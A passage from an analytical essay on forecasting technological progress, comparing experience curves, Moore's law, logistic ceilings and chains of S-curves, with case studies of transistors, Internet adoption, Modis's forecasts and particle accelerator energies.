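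C = C₀X^(−w)

This formula does not include time. Costs fall as companies produce more, and would stay the same if production stopped. Under Moore's law, in the general sense of an exponential fall in cost over time, costs would keep falling even then.

In 1979, Sahal showed that a cost that falls with cumulative production can also appear to fall exponentially with time. If cumulative production grows exponentially, as X = X₀e^(rt), then an experience curve with cost proportional to X^(−w) gives a cost proportional to e^(−wrt), which falls exponentially at rate wr. The logarithm of cost then follows a straight line when plotted against either time or the logarithm of cumulative production.

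*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated w, r and the fall in cost for 51 products. The table converts the paper's figures for four of these products into percentages.

| Product | Growth of cumulative production per year | Fall in cost per doubling of production | Annual fall in cost from Sahal's formula | Measured annual fall |
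|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 79% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| DRAM memory | 89% | 38% | 35% | 36% |
| Hard disks | 84% | 47% | 43% | 45% |
| Solar panels | 37% | 23% | 11% | 11% |

Hardware costs fell several times as fast as solar panel costs because each doubling of production reduced hardware costs more, and the doublings came more often. If transistor production had grown at solar's rate while the saving per doubling stayed the same, the cost of a transistor would have fallen by about 24% a year instead of 39%.

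Under the experience curve, costs fall more slowly when production stops growing, much as progress slows when research effort stops growing. If factories had made the same number of transistors every year, cumulative production would have grown linearly and costs would have fallen about fivefold in ten years. With growing production, they fell about 145-fold.

The close match in the table does not show that production caused the fall in cost, because any two exponential trends form a power law when plotted against each other, even if they are unrelated. Georgiev, Chatterjee and Iannacchione (2016), in *Exponential Self-Organization and Moore's Law*, found such power laws between the transistor counts, speed and power use of Intel processors from 1971 to 2013, and attributed them to positive feedback. Feedback could produce these power laws, but so could separate causes that each grew exponentially.

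Lower prices could also cause higher production, because people buy more chips when they are cheaper. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge this problem of reverse causation but set it aside. If production lowers prices and lower prices raise production, the two effects form a feedback loop. Its exponent is w multiplied by the percentage rise in annual sales that follows a 1% price cut. For transistors, w is about 0.85, so production would grow faster than exponentially if a 1% price cut raised sales by more than about 1.2%.

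### Forecasting the past

A good fit to old data is weak evidence that a rule will forecast well, so researchers have tested these rules by hindcasting. They fit a rule to the data available at some past date, then compare its forecast with what happened next.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. The rules were Moore's law, Wright's law and four alternatives based on annual production or on combinations of variables. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Nordhaus's rule, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. The choice of technology affected the size of the errors about ten times as much as the choice of rule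 did.

Nagy and colleagues used solar data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of residential solar electricity under Moore's law, and the expected errors were large. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with a range from 3 to 12, and 2 cents for 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11. These ranges show the typical size of an error, so the true cost could quite easily fall outside them.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide such ranges should be. They treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of cost falls by a fixed amount each year plus or minus a random shock. A lucky year lowers costs permanently, because the next year starts from the new level. If K is the typical size of a shock and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years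 ahead is about:

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from the error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further ahead the trend is projected. Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, and found that errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next, so they added a correction for this.

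Their corrected formula and their figures for transistors, based on 37 yearly changes, give a central forecast of a 150-fold fall in cost over ten years, with a 95% range from about 15-fold to 1,500-fold. At either end of the range, costs would be four to five years ahead of or behind the central forecast.

Errors of this size make it very hard to tell the growth curves apart. In the comparison of curves at the start, the double exponential was five times as high as the ordinary exponential after twenty years. For transistor costs, one standard deviation after twenty years is a factor of about six. If progress by 2000 had exceeded an exponential forecast made in 1980 by a factor of five, the forecaster could not have said whether progress had accelerated or the difference was due to chance.

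Still, the hindcasts support constant percentage growth as a working assumption for a decade or so. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved when they used longer histories, which would not happen if growth rates were constantly changing. Beyond eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although they had much less data for forecasts that long. The test also somewhat favored exponential growth. Farmer and Lafond first dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because these showed no significant improvement over the full period, which a forecaster could not have known in advance.

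Other tests gave mixed results. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, describes one that fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts up to 2014. The prediction intervals covered all the counts from 2014 to 2018, but four years is a short test. The review also describes a study of six energy technologies in which every method tended to underestimate progress.

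Lafond and colleagues compared Moore's and Wright's laws again and found Wright's only slightly better, even though they favored it by assuming that future production was known, which no forecaster can do. The two laws were hard to tell apart because cumulative production grows so smoothly. Annual output may rise or fall sharply, but each year adds only a fraction to the total, so the total still looks like a steady exponential.

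### Combinations of ideas

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, try to explain why some technologies respond to effort so much better than others, which research budgets and production do not explain. In their model, inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, as the Wright brothers did when they borrowed ideas from bicycles, birds and windmills to work out how to control an aeroplane. Each new idea can be used in later combinations, so the stock of ideas grows exponentially.

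Combining ideas produces exponential growth only if the number of successful combinations rises in proportion to the stock of ideas. Ten ideas form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so if inventors could try every pair, the flow of new ideas would rise with the square of the stock and growth would be hyperbolic. Combinations can also run out. In Basnet and Magee's model, inventors can continue only because science keeps supplying them with new basic ideas about natural phenomena.

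Technologies improve at rates ranging from 3% to 65% a year, and Basnet and Magee attribute the differences to two features of the technologies themselves rather than to research effort or production. One is how many other parts an engineer has to adjust after changing a single part. Engineers can divide a chip into fairly independent blocks, but an engine has parts that must carry power, bear loads and shed heat together. The other is how strongly performance depends on the dimension engineers are changing. Few products gain as much from a change in size as transistors do from shrinking. These features could explain why b is so much lower for chips than for the economy as a whole.

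### Customers and roadmaps

Demand could explain why chip companies kept increasing their research budgets. According to Rock's law, a rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. If chip prices stay the same, sales have to grow at a similar pace to pay for the factories. Customers will buy that many chips only if other engineers build computers fast enough to use them, with better memory, cooling and connections, and if people have enough work for those computers. Exponential growth in chips then depends on exponential growth in whole systems and in their use.

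If rising research effort and production drive the growth, a shortage of customers could end it before physical limits do. Tuomi argued this in 2002, but new uses for chips kept appearing.

Another explanation is that the industry made Moore's law come true by planning for it. A new generation of chips needs new manufacturing machines, materials and design software at the same time, so a company that is ready two years before its suppliers gains nothing. A published roadmap gives everyone a common date. Bloom and colleagues note that research programmes often treat the doubling of transistor density as a target. If so, the growth rate in their equation also determines research effort, because companies fix the rate at 35%, find that each doubling is 15% harder than the last, and raise their budgets to match.

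A target can make progress more regular, but only where progress is possible. Clock speeds, for example, stalled despite the industry's roadmap. Exponential improvement also doesn't require a roadmap, since Nagy and colleagues found that the costs of beer production and offshore gas pipelines followed Moore's law too, though at a slower rate.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

When research effort, production and performance all grow exponentially, the data fit every one of these explanations. Nagy and colleagues wrote in 2013 that their database had too few cases of non-exponential production to distinguish Wright's law from Moore's. The most useful evidence would come from industries where one input changed suddenly and the others did not.

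If production grew half as fast, the cost of a transistor would fall by about 22% a year instead of 39% under Wright's law, but would still fall by 39% under Moore's. Some evidence already counts against a strict experience curve. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee in which technologies improved substantially before companies had produced much. They also cite a study by Magee and others that measured experience by patents and found that costs fell exponentially even where patents had not grown exponentially.

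The AI boom is a similar rough test. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose sixteenfold in under three years, but performance per dollar grew no faster than its average since 2016. If experience producing AI chips were the main cause of their improvement, this surge should have sped up that improvement. However, AI chips share manufacturing processes with many other products, whose output grew more slowly, and NVIDIA's prices depend on profit margins as well as costs. Demand can also push prices up in the short run, as it has for memory since 2024.

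Testing the importance of research effort would require a field whose research budget stopped growing while its market kept expanding. If b is 0.2, growth should fall from 35% to about 21% a year within a decade. If Basnet and Magee's two features determine the rate, it should hardly change. Researchers could also measure those features for a new technology and predict its rate of improvement before the data are available.

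Feedback is the hardest cause to isolate, because the equation for chips combines the help researchers get from computers with the growing difficulty of their problems. An experiment could separate the two by giving some research teams much more computing power than others, while keeping team size and research problems the same. If the better-equipped teams made no faster progress, the exponential growth in computing would have to come from people, money and production.

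## Ceilings, and how early data can reveal them

The models based on feedback, research effort and production have no upper limit, so their growth may slow but never stops. In the real world, matter, money and perhaps useful knowledge are finite, so any growth curve must eventually flatten. A forecaster needs to know how high the ceiling is and how early the data begin to bend toward it.

### From a limit to the logistic curve

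Suppose that W counts the useful facts people know about building computers, and that the feedback exponent is 1, so dW/dt = cW. Now suppose that nature contains only M such facts. Researchers who search at random will sometimes find facts they already have. The chance that a find is new equals the share still undiscovered, 1 − W/M. Multiplying the original growth by this chance gives:

dW/dt = cW(1 − W/M)

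This is the logistic equation with a ceiling of M. Sandberg writes it as X′ = r(K − X)X, where K is the ceiling and rK is the initial growth rate. The same reasoning applies to epidemics and new products. Each user may persuade acquaintances to buy a product, but only those who don't yet own one can become new users.

Other kinds of limits would produce differently shaped curves. If researchers find the easy facts first, progress slows sooner than the logistic predicts. A physical barrier may have no effect until engineers run into it, so growth continues at its full rate and then stops. Clock speeds stopped rising almost this abruptly. Intel's fastest desktop processor went from 300 MHz in 1997 to 2 GHz four years later, a more than sixfold increase. At 2 GHz, it had reached 57% of the roughly 3.5 GHz at which speeds stalled. On a logistic curve, percentage growth would have fallen by more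 than half by then.

If growth follows dW/dt = cW^a(1 − W/M) with a feedback exponent a above 1, the percentage growth rate rises until W reaches (a − 1)/a of the ceiling M. That point is 9% of the ceiling if a is 1.1, which leaves about three and a half doublings, and half the ceiling if a is 2.

### Possible limits on computing

Heat stopped the growth of clock speed around 2004, and it also limits how many layers of circuits engineers can stack, because the inner layers cannot easily shed their heat. Both limits depend on how much energy each operation uses, so a device that uses less energy per operation can run faster or hold more layers.

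The physicist Rolf Landauer calculated a minimum for that energy in 1961. At room temperature, erasing one bit releases at least 3 × 10^(−21) joules. The RTX 4090 graphics card draws up to 450 watts and performs about 1.3 × 10^15 4-bit operations a second, so each operation uses about 3 × 10^(−13) joules. If an operation erases about a hundred bits, the card uses roughly a million times the minimum. That leaves about 20 doublings of efficiency, which would take 40 to 60 years at one doubling every two or three years. The practical limit is probably closer, because signals have to stand out from thermal noise. Landauer's limit applies to every computer that erases information, whatever its material. Designs that avoid erasing bits could in principle use less energy, but nobody has built a competitive one.

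The size of atoms sets a nearer limit, but only on how many transistors fit in a single flat layer. The "2-nanometre" label no longer describes any part of a transistor. On the newest chips, the gates of neighbouring transistors are still more than 40 nanometres apart, which is close to 200 silicon atoms. Electrons leak through barriers only a few nanometres thick, so the spacing cannot shrink to a few atoms. If engineers could reduce it from 45 to 10 nanometres and shrink everything else in proportion, density would rise about twentyfold. That would take about thirteen years at Zhang's pace of one doubling in about three years. Engineers could get around the limit by stacking layers, though this would add heat and expense.

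The ultimate physical limits are much further away. Sandberg cites a bound on how much information fits into a given space with a given energy, which is about 10^43 bits for an object of one kilogram and one metre. Seagate's 44-terabyte disk holds about 3.5 × 10^14 bits, so storage could double about 95 times before reaching the bound. At one doubling every two years, that would take 190 years. Sandberg also notes that even a civilization spreading through space at the speed of light would control a volume that grows only as the cube of time. After a century, the volume would grow by about 3% a year, and after a thousand years by 0.3%. Exponential growth in anything that needs matter would therefore have to end, although Sandberg thinks it less obvious that knowledge or culture has such a limit.

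Chipmakers may run out of money before they reach physical limits. A leading chip factory now costs roughly $25 billion. If the cost doubles every four years, in line with Rock's law, one factory will cost about $800 billion in twenty years, more than three years of spending on AI chips at the late-2025 rate. In forty years, it will cost $25 trillion, about a fifth of what the world now produces in a year. Chip sales can keep pace with these costs for a while, but they cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely. This limit applies to any technology that needs such factories, but cheaper manufacturing methods would avoid it.

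A lack of demand would affect every kind of computer. Modis expects computing power to fall at least 25 orders of magnitude short of the 10^50 calculations a second that Kurzweil gives as the ultimate level, mainly because he thinks people will stop wanting more, just as they stopped wanting faster cars and thinner pocket calculators. But that would still allow up to 10^25 calculations a second. If both figures describe a single machine, that machine could be nearly eight billion times as fast as an RTX 4090 at 4-bit arithmetic. At one doubling every two years, getting there would take about 66 years. The surge in spending on AI chips since 2023 also gives little sign that demand is running out.

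A finite stock of useful discoveries would also limit every technology, but nobody knows its size. Chip research has become harder in a way that fits steadily increasing difficulty better than a nearby logistic ceiling on transistor counts. On a logistic curve, research productivity is proportional to the room left below the ceiling. It would still be at 94% of its original level when the count reached 6% of the ceiling, then fall to an eighteenth of the original level within about four more doublings. Bloom and colleagues found an eighteenfold fall over some 22 doublings.

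### Modis's argument from natural growth

Modis argued, without starting from any of these limits, that the exponential trends in computing must be the early parts of S-curves, because the growth of computing is natural growth and natural growth is always logistic.

To support the first premise, he cites rabbits in a fenced field, rumours and diseases. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) says that using the logistic requires a well-defined "species" that can multiply and a niche of finite size. He also allows forecasters to infer logistic growth when their data fit a large section of an S-curve well. He recalls Cesare Marchetti, a veteran of logistic forecasting, saying half-jokingly that anything with a beginning and an end will fit a logistic. If that is even roughly true, a good fit reveals little about the cause of the growth. Forecasters can't make this inference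 from early data anyway, because early data cover only a small section of the curve.

The second premise is weaker. Computer users fit Modis's conditions fairly well, since they recruit other users from a finite population, but transistors per chip do not. Using better computers to design better chips might count as multiplication, but nobody has identified a niche of known size that transistors are filling.

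According to Modis, Kurzweil agrees that his exponentials will eventually become S-curves but thinks this will happen so long after the singularity that it doesn't matter. They disagree about the height of the ceiling, which can't be determined just from the fact that growth must end somewhere. A quantity that doubles every two years would reach a ceiling of ten times today's level in less than seven years, and a ceiling of ten billion times today's level in 66 years.

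In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis tries to estimate the height of a trend's ceiling from its "knee", the point where growth starts to look explosive. He argues that the knee must be between 10% and 13% of the way to the ceiling. Above 13%, the S-curve would differ visibly from an exponential. Below 10%, he thinks, a process cannot seriously affect society, just as a seedling less than a tenth of its final height is still vulnerable to rabbits. Any trend now approaching its knee could therefore grow only seven- to tenfold more, which does not concern him.

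The 13% figure implies only a minimum amount of remaining growth. A curve that still looks exponential is probably below 13% of its ceiling and could be far below. The maximum depends entirely on the seedling analogy, but a technology's effect on society depends on what it can do now, not on what share of its eventual growth it has completed. Intel's Pentium of 1993 had 3.1 million transistors, and personal computers were already changing office work. Since then, the number of transistors on one piece of silicon has risen about 30,000-fold. One of Modis's own examples also breaks the rule. He suggests that the knee for American oil came in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport, but cumulative production was then only about 7% of its ceiling.

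### How visible the bend is

Let p be the share of its ceiling M that a logistic curve has reached, so N = pM. Rearranging the solution of the logistic equation gives e^(r(t − t₀)) = p/(1 − p). The exponential that the logistic follows at the start is Me^(r(t − t₀)), which equals Mp/(1 − p). This is 1/(1 − p) times the logistic's value, pM, so the exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p) of that value. At that point, the logistic's relative growth rate has fallen from r to r(1 − p).

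The table shows the result for a quantity that initially grows by a continuous 35% a year.

| Share of ceiling | Exponential is higher by | Growth per year | Years until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 34.7% | 13.1 |
| 5% | 5% | 33.3% | 8.4 |
| 13% | 15% | 30.5% | 5.4 |
| 25% | 33% | 26.3% | 3.1 |
| 50% | 100% | 17.5% | 0 |

Modis thinks most readers will agree that nobody can confuse the two curves when they are 15% apart. But at a growth rate of 35% a year, that gap amounts to about five months of growth, and a chip arriving five months late would hardly convince anyone that the trend was ending.

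Forecasters don't know which exponential an S-curve follows at the start, so they have to fit one to the data. The fitted exponential grows more slowly than the original, which hides part of the gap between the original and the S-curve. In Modis's oil example, an exponential fitted about as well as the S-curve until cumulative production, which is unusually smooth, reached around 20% of its ceiling.

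Whether a forecaster notices the slowdown in time depends on how much growth varies from year to year. If the level starts at 13% of the ceiling, it reaches 46% after five years, and growth over that period averages about 25% a year instead of 35%. If a typical year deviates from the trend by 5 percentage points, the five-year average has a typical error of about 2 points, so the 10-point slowdown is clear. But Farmer and Lafond's figures for transistor costs imply yearly deviations of roughly 25 points. That raises the typical error of the average to 11 points, so the slowdown might be chance, even though the level can only slightly more than double before it reaches the ceiling.

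A real slowdown can also happen without a ceiling. Estimates from Bloom and colleagues imply that if research effort stopped growing, a technology's growth rate would fall by about 13% each time its level doubled. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls by a similar 15% as the level rises from 13% to 26% of the ceiling, then by 35% over the next doubling. The two kinds of slowdown therefore become easy to tell apart only when the technology reaches about half its ceiling.

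Internet use is a good example of a misleading slowdown. The World Economic Forum's *Why is internet growth slowing down?* (2016) reported that growth in Internet users had fallen from over 70% a year in 1996 to under 10% in 2015. Growth in mobile phone subscriptions had slowed similarly, but the number of subscriptions was close to 100% of the population, while Internet use was still below 50%. On a logistic curve, such a large fall in growth would mean that Internet use had passed 80% of its ceiling, so the ceiling would be no more than about 60% of humanity. In 2026, 76% of people use the Internet, according to IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026), which cites estimates by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

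### The uncertainty of a fitted ceiling

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured how well a fit can find the ceiling. They simulated data with known amounts of noise and fitted about 35,000 S-curves to them. If the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to better than 10%, the uncertainty in the ceiling was less than 20% at a confidence level of 90%. (Modis later quoted the same 20% with 95% confidence.)

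Such a result is useful for a product that sells over many years, but it comes late for fast-growing technologies, because only one doubling is left once the data cover half the curve. Earlier estimates are far less certain. For a curve that was 23% complete, Modis reports an uncertainty in the ceiling of up to 75% in either direction, again with 90% confidence. Growth would already be 92% complete if the ceiling were at the low end of that range, but only 13% complete if it were at the high end.

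These error ranges also assume that growth is logistic. Modis's two forecasts for world population show how much this assumption matters. In one, he fitted a logistic to estimates since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700. (He describes this curve as 23% complete, but the six billion people of 2000 were only 0.3% of 1.75 trillion.) Even an error of 75% would leave a ceiling of more than 400 billion. The other forecast, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025), uses only data since 1950 and gives 9 billion people in 2040, on a curve that had passed its fastest growth by 1997. He reconciles such curves by suggesting that another S-curve could follow the present one. In that case, a fitted ceiling may be only a pause, and its error range does not cover any later growth.

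Modis also warned in 2007 that all fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low, because the fitted curve flattens as early as the procedure allows. To compensate, he makes several fits and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. That was within the expected error, and he considers it bad luck.

Some of his fits produced very good forecasts. From data up to 1988, he forecast that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all deaths in the United States, when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. The figures for 1989 to 1998 were consistent with his forecast. Epidemics also have a clear mechanism for logistic growth.

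### Modis's forecasts for technology

#### Transistors per processor

In 2012, Modis forecast that the number of transistors per processor would rise less than eightfold and reach its ceiling by the late 2020s. He based the factor of eight on Gordon Moore's expectation of three more generations of chips, each doubling the number of transistors, rather than on the shape of the data. He also imposed the ceiling's date on his fit.

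His chart ends with Intel's Poulson processor of 2012, which had 3.1 billion transistors, so his ceiling was at most about 25 billion. The table compares that ceiling with manufacturers' figures for later chips.

| Chip | Pieces of silicon | Transistors | Multiple of Poulson |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Telum II, mainframe processor, 2024 | 1 | 43 billion | 14 |
| Apple M3 Max, processor with graphics, 2023 | 1 | 92 billion | 30 |
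| Apple M3 Ultra, processor with graphics, 2025 | 2 | 184 billion | 59 |
| NVIDIA B200, AI chip, 2024 | 2 | 208 billion | 67 |

All four are above the forecast ceiling. The Telum II is the fairest comparison because it is a single piece of silicon without a large graphics processor, and even it has 14 times as many transistors as Poulson. NVIDIA's chips also passed the limit when compared with their own predecessors. Each half of the B200 has 104 billion transistors, about 15 times as many as the company's largest chip of 2012.

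Modis was right that growth would slow, at least for single pieces of silicon. If transistor counts had doubled every two years from Poulson, they would have reached about 200 billion in 2024. The two-piece packages are close to that number, but the Telum II has less than a quarter of it. A forecaster could therefore conclude that exponential growth has continued by counting packages, but counting single processors shows a clear slowdown.

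Modis also saw a sign of an S-curve in the change in Moore's doubling time from one year to two. But on a logistic curve, the relative growth rate falls to half its initial value only when the level reaches half the ceiling. If the change had been a logistic slowdown, the number of components on a chip could have doubled only once more after the 1970s.

#### Internet users

In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) concluded that the Internet's boom years were over. Only 8% of people outside the United States and Europe used it, and he thought significant growth there would not come for a couple of decades. In the 2012 chapter, he put the share outside the United States and the European Union at 18% and forecast a ceiling of 33% in ten years.

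The forecast was out of date almost immediately. Asymco's *on the future of the internet and everything* (2014) puts the number of users at 2.5 billion at the end of 2012. Even if all of the roughly 0.8 billion people in the United States and the European Union were online, at least 27% of people elsewhere were too. By 2026, the world had 6.3 billion users. The same calculation puts the share elsewhere at 73% or more, over twice the forecast ceiling. The ceilings for rich countries also seem to have been too low. Modis put them at 72% in the United States and about 67% in the European Union, but IT-Online reports 93% for high-income countries as a whole.

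Modis expected about a decade of slow growth before a new S-curve, but the slowdown did not come. The share of the world's population online passed 25% in 2009 and 50% in 2019, according to the ITU figures in ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo supera por* (2026).

He could defend his forecast by pointing out that he wrote in 2007 that a logistic forecast holds only under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that occurred during the period covered by the data. Cheap phones with Internet access arguably fell outside that period. But a forecaster in 2005 could not know which future inventions would count as exceptions, so the defence makes the forecast much less useful.

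A different logistic curve, from Asymco, came closer. Asymco didn't estimate the ceiling from the data, but assumed that everyone would eventually go online. Extending its figures for 2012 and 2013 gives about 85% for 2026. That is still 9 points too high, but growth followed an S-curve fairly well with the ceiling set by the size of the population.

#### Versions of Windows

Modis also used the time between new versions of Microsoft Windows to find a ceiling. He expected products to have their longest lives around the middle of a technology's growth and shorter lives as it approached the end. Windows XP had lasted longest, and its successors were lasting only a little more than half as long. He therefore estimated that Windows would have completed between 69% and 80% of its growth by 2012 and would stop growing by the late 2020s. But Windows 10, which came out in 2015, went more than six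 years without a successor, longer than Windows XP. By Modis's method, the midpoint would move from the early 2000s to the late 2010s.

#### Milestones

Modis's most ambitious forecast concerns change in general. He collected 302 important events from 15 timelines and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. He defined a milestone's importance as the amount of change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, so the change from each was inversely proportional to the time until the next.

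An exponential fit to these values predicted the next milestone in 2009 and four more by 2021. A logistic fit predicted the next one in 2033 and another in 2078. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024; first appeared in 2022) reported that no milestone had occurred in 25 years and took this as support for the logistic fit. It suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, bioengineering and other fields.

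In his 2025 paper, Modis counts AI alone as a milestone and dates it to 2023, 28 years after the Internet, which he dates to 1995. The exponential had predicted a gap of 14 years and the logistic 38, so the logistic was closer, but its prediction was ten years too long. A new fit puts the next milestone between 2050 and 2052.

The results of this method depend mostly on the assumption that all milestones are equally important. Modis does not measure change separately, so he derives his curve of "complexity" entirely from the list of dates. If the Internet mattered half as much as the printing press, its contribution to change should be half as large. He defends the assumption by saying that the milestones are all of the utmost importance and therefore approximately equal. But his formula makes importance depend on the time until the next milestone, so nobody can yet calculate the importance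 of AI.

His choice of events adds further uncertainty. For the original study, he guessed one of the timelines and added the dates to another. He acknowledged that the other lists had heavily biased both, and that one source was a biology professor's class assignment. The 2025 study's 128 events come mainly from two of the original study's timelines, a list he made with a colleague, and 25 events from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. He emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates but names only two who contributed. Those two and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions after seeing his list, so their suggestions were not independent of his choices.

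Modis also raises the possibility that milestones crowd together near the present only because people remember recent events better. He now thinks this is unlikely for a handful of supremely important events, especially those since the Renaissance. But a list compiled soon after ChatGPT's release, partly by ChatGPT, was likely to include AI.

Even if one accepts Modis's dates, they do not yet show the decline in the rate of change that he forecasts. In the 2025 study, the gaps are 55 years from modern physics to nuclear energy, 44 from nuclear energy to the Internet, and 28 from the Internet to AI. The gaps are still shrinking, and the longer ones are only forecasts. If another milestone of the same importance arrives before 2051, the gap after AI will be shorter than the one before it, and the rate of change will have risen again by his measure.

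## Whether successive S-curves add up to an exponential

Kurzweil agrees with Modis that every individual technology has a ceiling, but he thinks computing as a whole can keep growing exponentially because a new technology takes over each time an old one's growth levels off. For this to work, new technologies have to arrive often enough, and each needs enough room to improve.

### Kurzweil's five technologies

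In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil names five technologies used for computing since 1890. Electromechanical calculators processed the 1890 American census. Wartime codebreaking machines used relays, which are switches moved by electromagnets. Vacuum tubes switch currents without moving parts, and CBS used a vacuum-tube computer to predict Eisenhower's election. Transistors do the same job in a small piece of solid material, and integrated circuits put many transistors on one chip.

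These technologies led for very different lengths of time. Electromechanical calculators led for about fifty years. Relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors then led in turn between about 1940 and the late 1960s, and integrated circuits have led ever since.

Most of the growth also happened within a single technology. Nordhaus found that progress was slow before the Second World War. Transistor counts on integrated circuits, by contrast, doubled some 22 times between 1971 and 2014. The succession of technologies therefore can't explain why growth has been so steady since 1971, unless one counts integrated circuits as several technologies.

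Kurzweil also wrote that the time between such shifts was halving every decade. Separate transistors were the leading technology for roughly ten years, so by that rule a successor to integrated circuits should have arrived by about 1980. His claim covered all technology, but computing is his main example.

### The arithmetic of a chain

If each technology's ceiling is R times the previous one and a new technology arrives every T years, the level rises by a factor of R every T years, so the doubling time is T/log₂R. For example, if R is 100, the level doubles about 6.6 times every T years.

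| Each ceiling compared with the last | Years between arrivals | Doubling time | Growth in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 13.3 | 2.0 years | 1 million-fold |
| 100 times | 20 | 3.0 years | 10,000-fold |
| 30 times | 13.3 | 2.7 years | 27,000-fold |
| 1,000 times | 20 | 2.0 years | 1 million-fold |

A higher ceiling can offset a longer wait, as in the last row, but the growth rate stays constant only if every change in the wait comes with a matching change in the ceiling. One technology's S-curve can't be used to predict when the next technology will arrive or how high its ceiling will be, so the regularity has to come from something else, such as steadily rising research budgets.

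Each new technology also has to improve faster than the long-run trend, because it starts behind the old one and has to overtake it. Suppose performance doubles every two years in the long run, as in the first row, and each technology's performance doubles every year when it is young. If everyone uses the best technology available, performance only doubles in the first half of each 13.3-year cycle, then rises about fiftyfold in the second half. An analyst could easily mistake the slow half for a permanent ceiling and the fast half for an explosion. Yet on a logarithmic chart, performance stays within a factor of five of a straight line, a gap that would hardly show on one covering as wide a range as Kurzweil's.

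The type of growth depends on the time between arrivals. If that time halves every decade, as Kurzweil claimed, growth is double exponential. If each interval is half as long as the one before, growth is hyperbolic and becomes infinite in less than 27 years.

### The energy of particle accelerators

Physicists use accelerators to smash particles together at high energies. The physicist Stanley Livingston plotted the energy of each new accelerator against the year it started. *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve*, by beamjockey, quotes him as saying that the record energy rose tenfold every six years. *Big and Small* (Ekers, 2010) describes the record as the kind of chain Kurzweil has in mind. Each type of accelerator improved exponentially until it reached a ceiling, then another type replaced it, and energy rose by a factor of ten billion in the sixty years after 1930.

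The chain was fairly smooth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) found no machine more than ten years ahead of the previous trend. But ten years at Livingston's rate is almost a fiftyfold increase, so the finding rules out only very large jumps.

The steepness of the trend depends on the chart's unusual unit. According to Symmetry's *Livingston plot*, the chart shows the energy a particle would need to produce the same collision by hitting a proton at rest. *Modern and Future Colliders* (Shiltsev and Zimmermann, 2020) shows that when a proton with an energy of 7,000 billion electronvolts (GeV) hits a proton at rest, the collision energy is only about 120 GeV. When two such protons meet head-on, it is 14,000 GeV. To match that with a stationary target, the beam would need about 15,000 times as much energy. The switch to colliding beams therefore moved machines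 far up Livingston's chart without giving the beam particles any more energy. Measured by collision energy, growth was tenfold per decade, which means it doubled every three years instead of in less than two.

Growth slowed sharply in the early 1990s. In the table, the highest energy each machine reached comes from Shiltsev and Zimmermann, and CERN's plans come from Super's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* (2026).

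| Collider | First year | Collision energy (GeV) | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersecting Storage Rings | 1971 | 63 | – |
| Super Proton–Antiproton Synchrotron | 1981 | 910 | 14 times in 10 years |
| Tevatron | 1987 | 1,960 | 2 times in 6 years |
| Large Hadron Collider (LHC) | 2009 | 13,000 | 7 times in 22 years |
| Future Circular Collider, proton version | after 2070 | 100,000 | 8 times in over 60 years |

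The LHC now runs at 13,600 GeV. If collision energy had kept rising tenfold per decade after the Tevatron, it would now be more than a thousand times higher than that. In *High Energy Colliders*, Palmer used a slower version of Livingston's trend and expected the LHC to fall almost exactly on it in 2005. Even that trend would have raised collision energy about fortyfold since 2005.

*High energy particle colliders* (2012) attributes the slowdown to the size, complexity and cost of the machines. Much of the earlier growth had come from building bigger machines. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018) compares the LHC, which is 9 kilometres across, with an early cyclotron that was 32 centimetres across. The LHC is about 28,000 times as wide and gives each proton about 5 million times as much energy, so better technology contributed a factor of only about 200.

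The cost per GeV also fell about 200-fold between CERN's 1959 accelerator and the LHC, halving about every six years. But collision energy had been doubling every three years, so each record machine cost more than the last. Governments stopped work on three large colliders between 1983 and 1993, including one in Texas designed for 40,000 GeV. Ekers notes that science had escaped earlier funding limits by moving from individual researchers to institutes, then to nations and finally to international projects, which leaves no larger group to share the cost.

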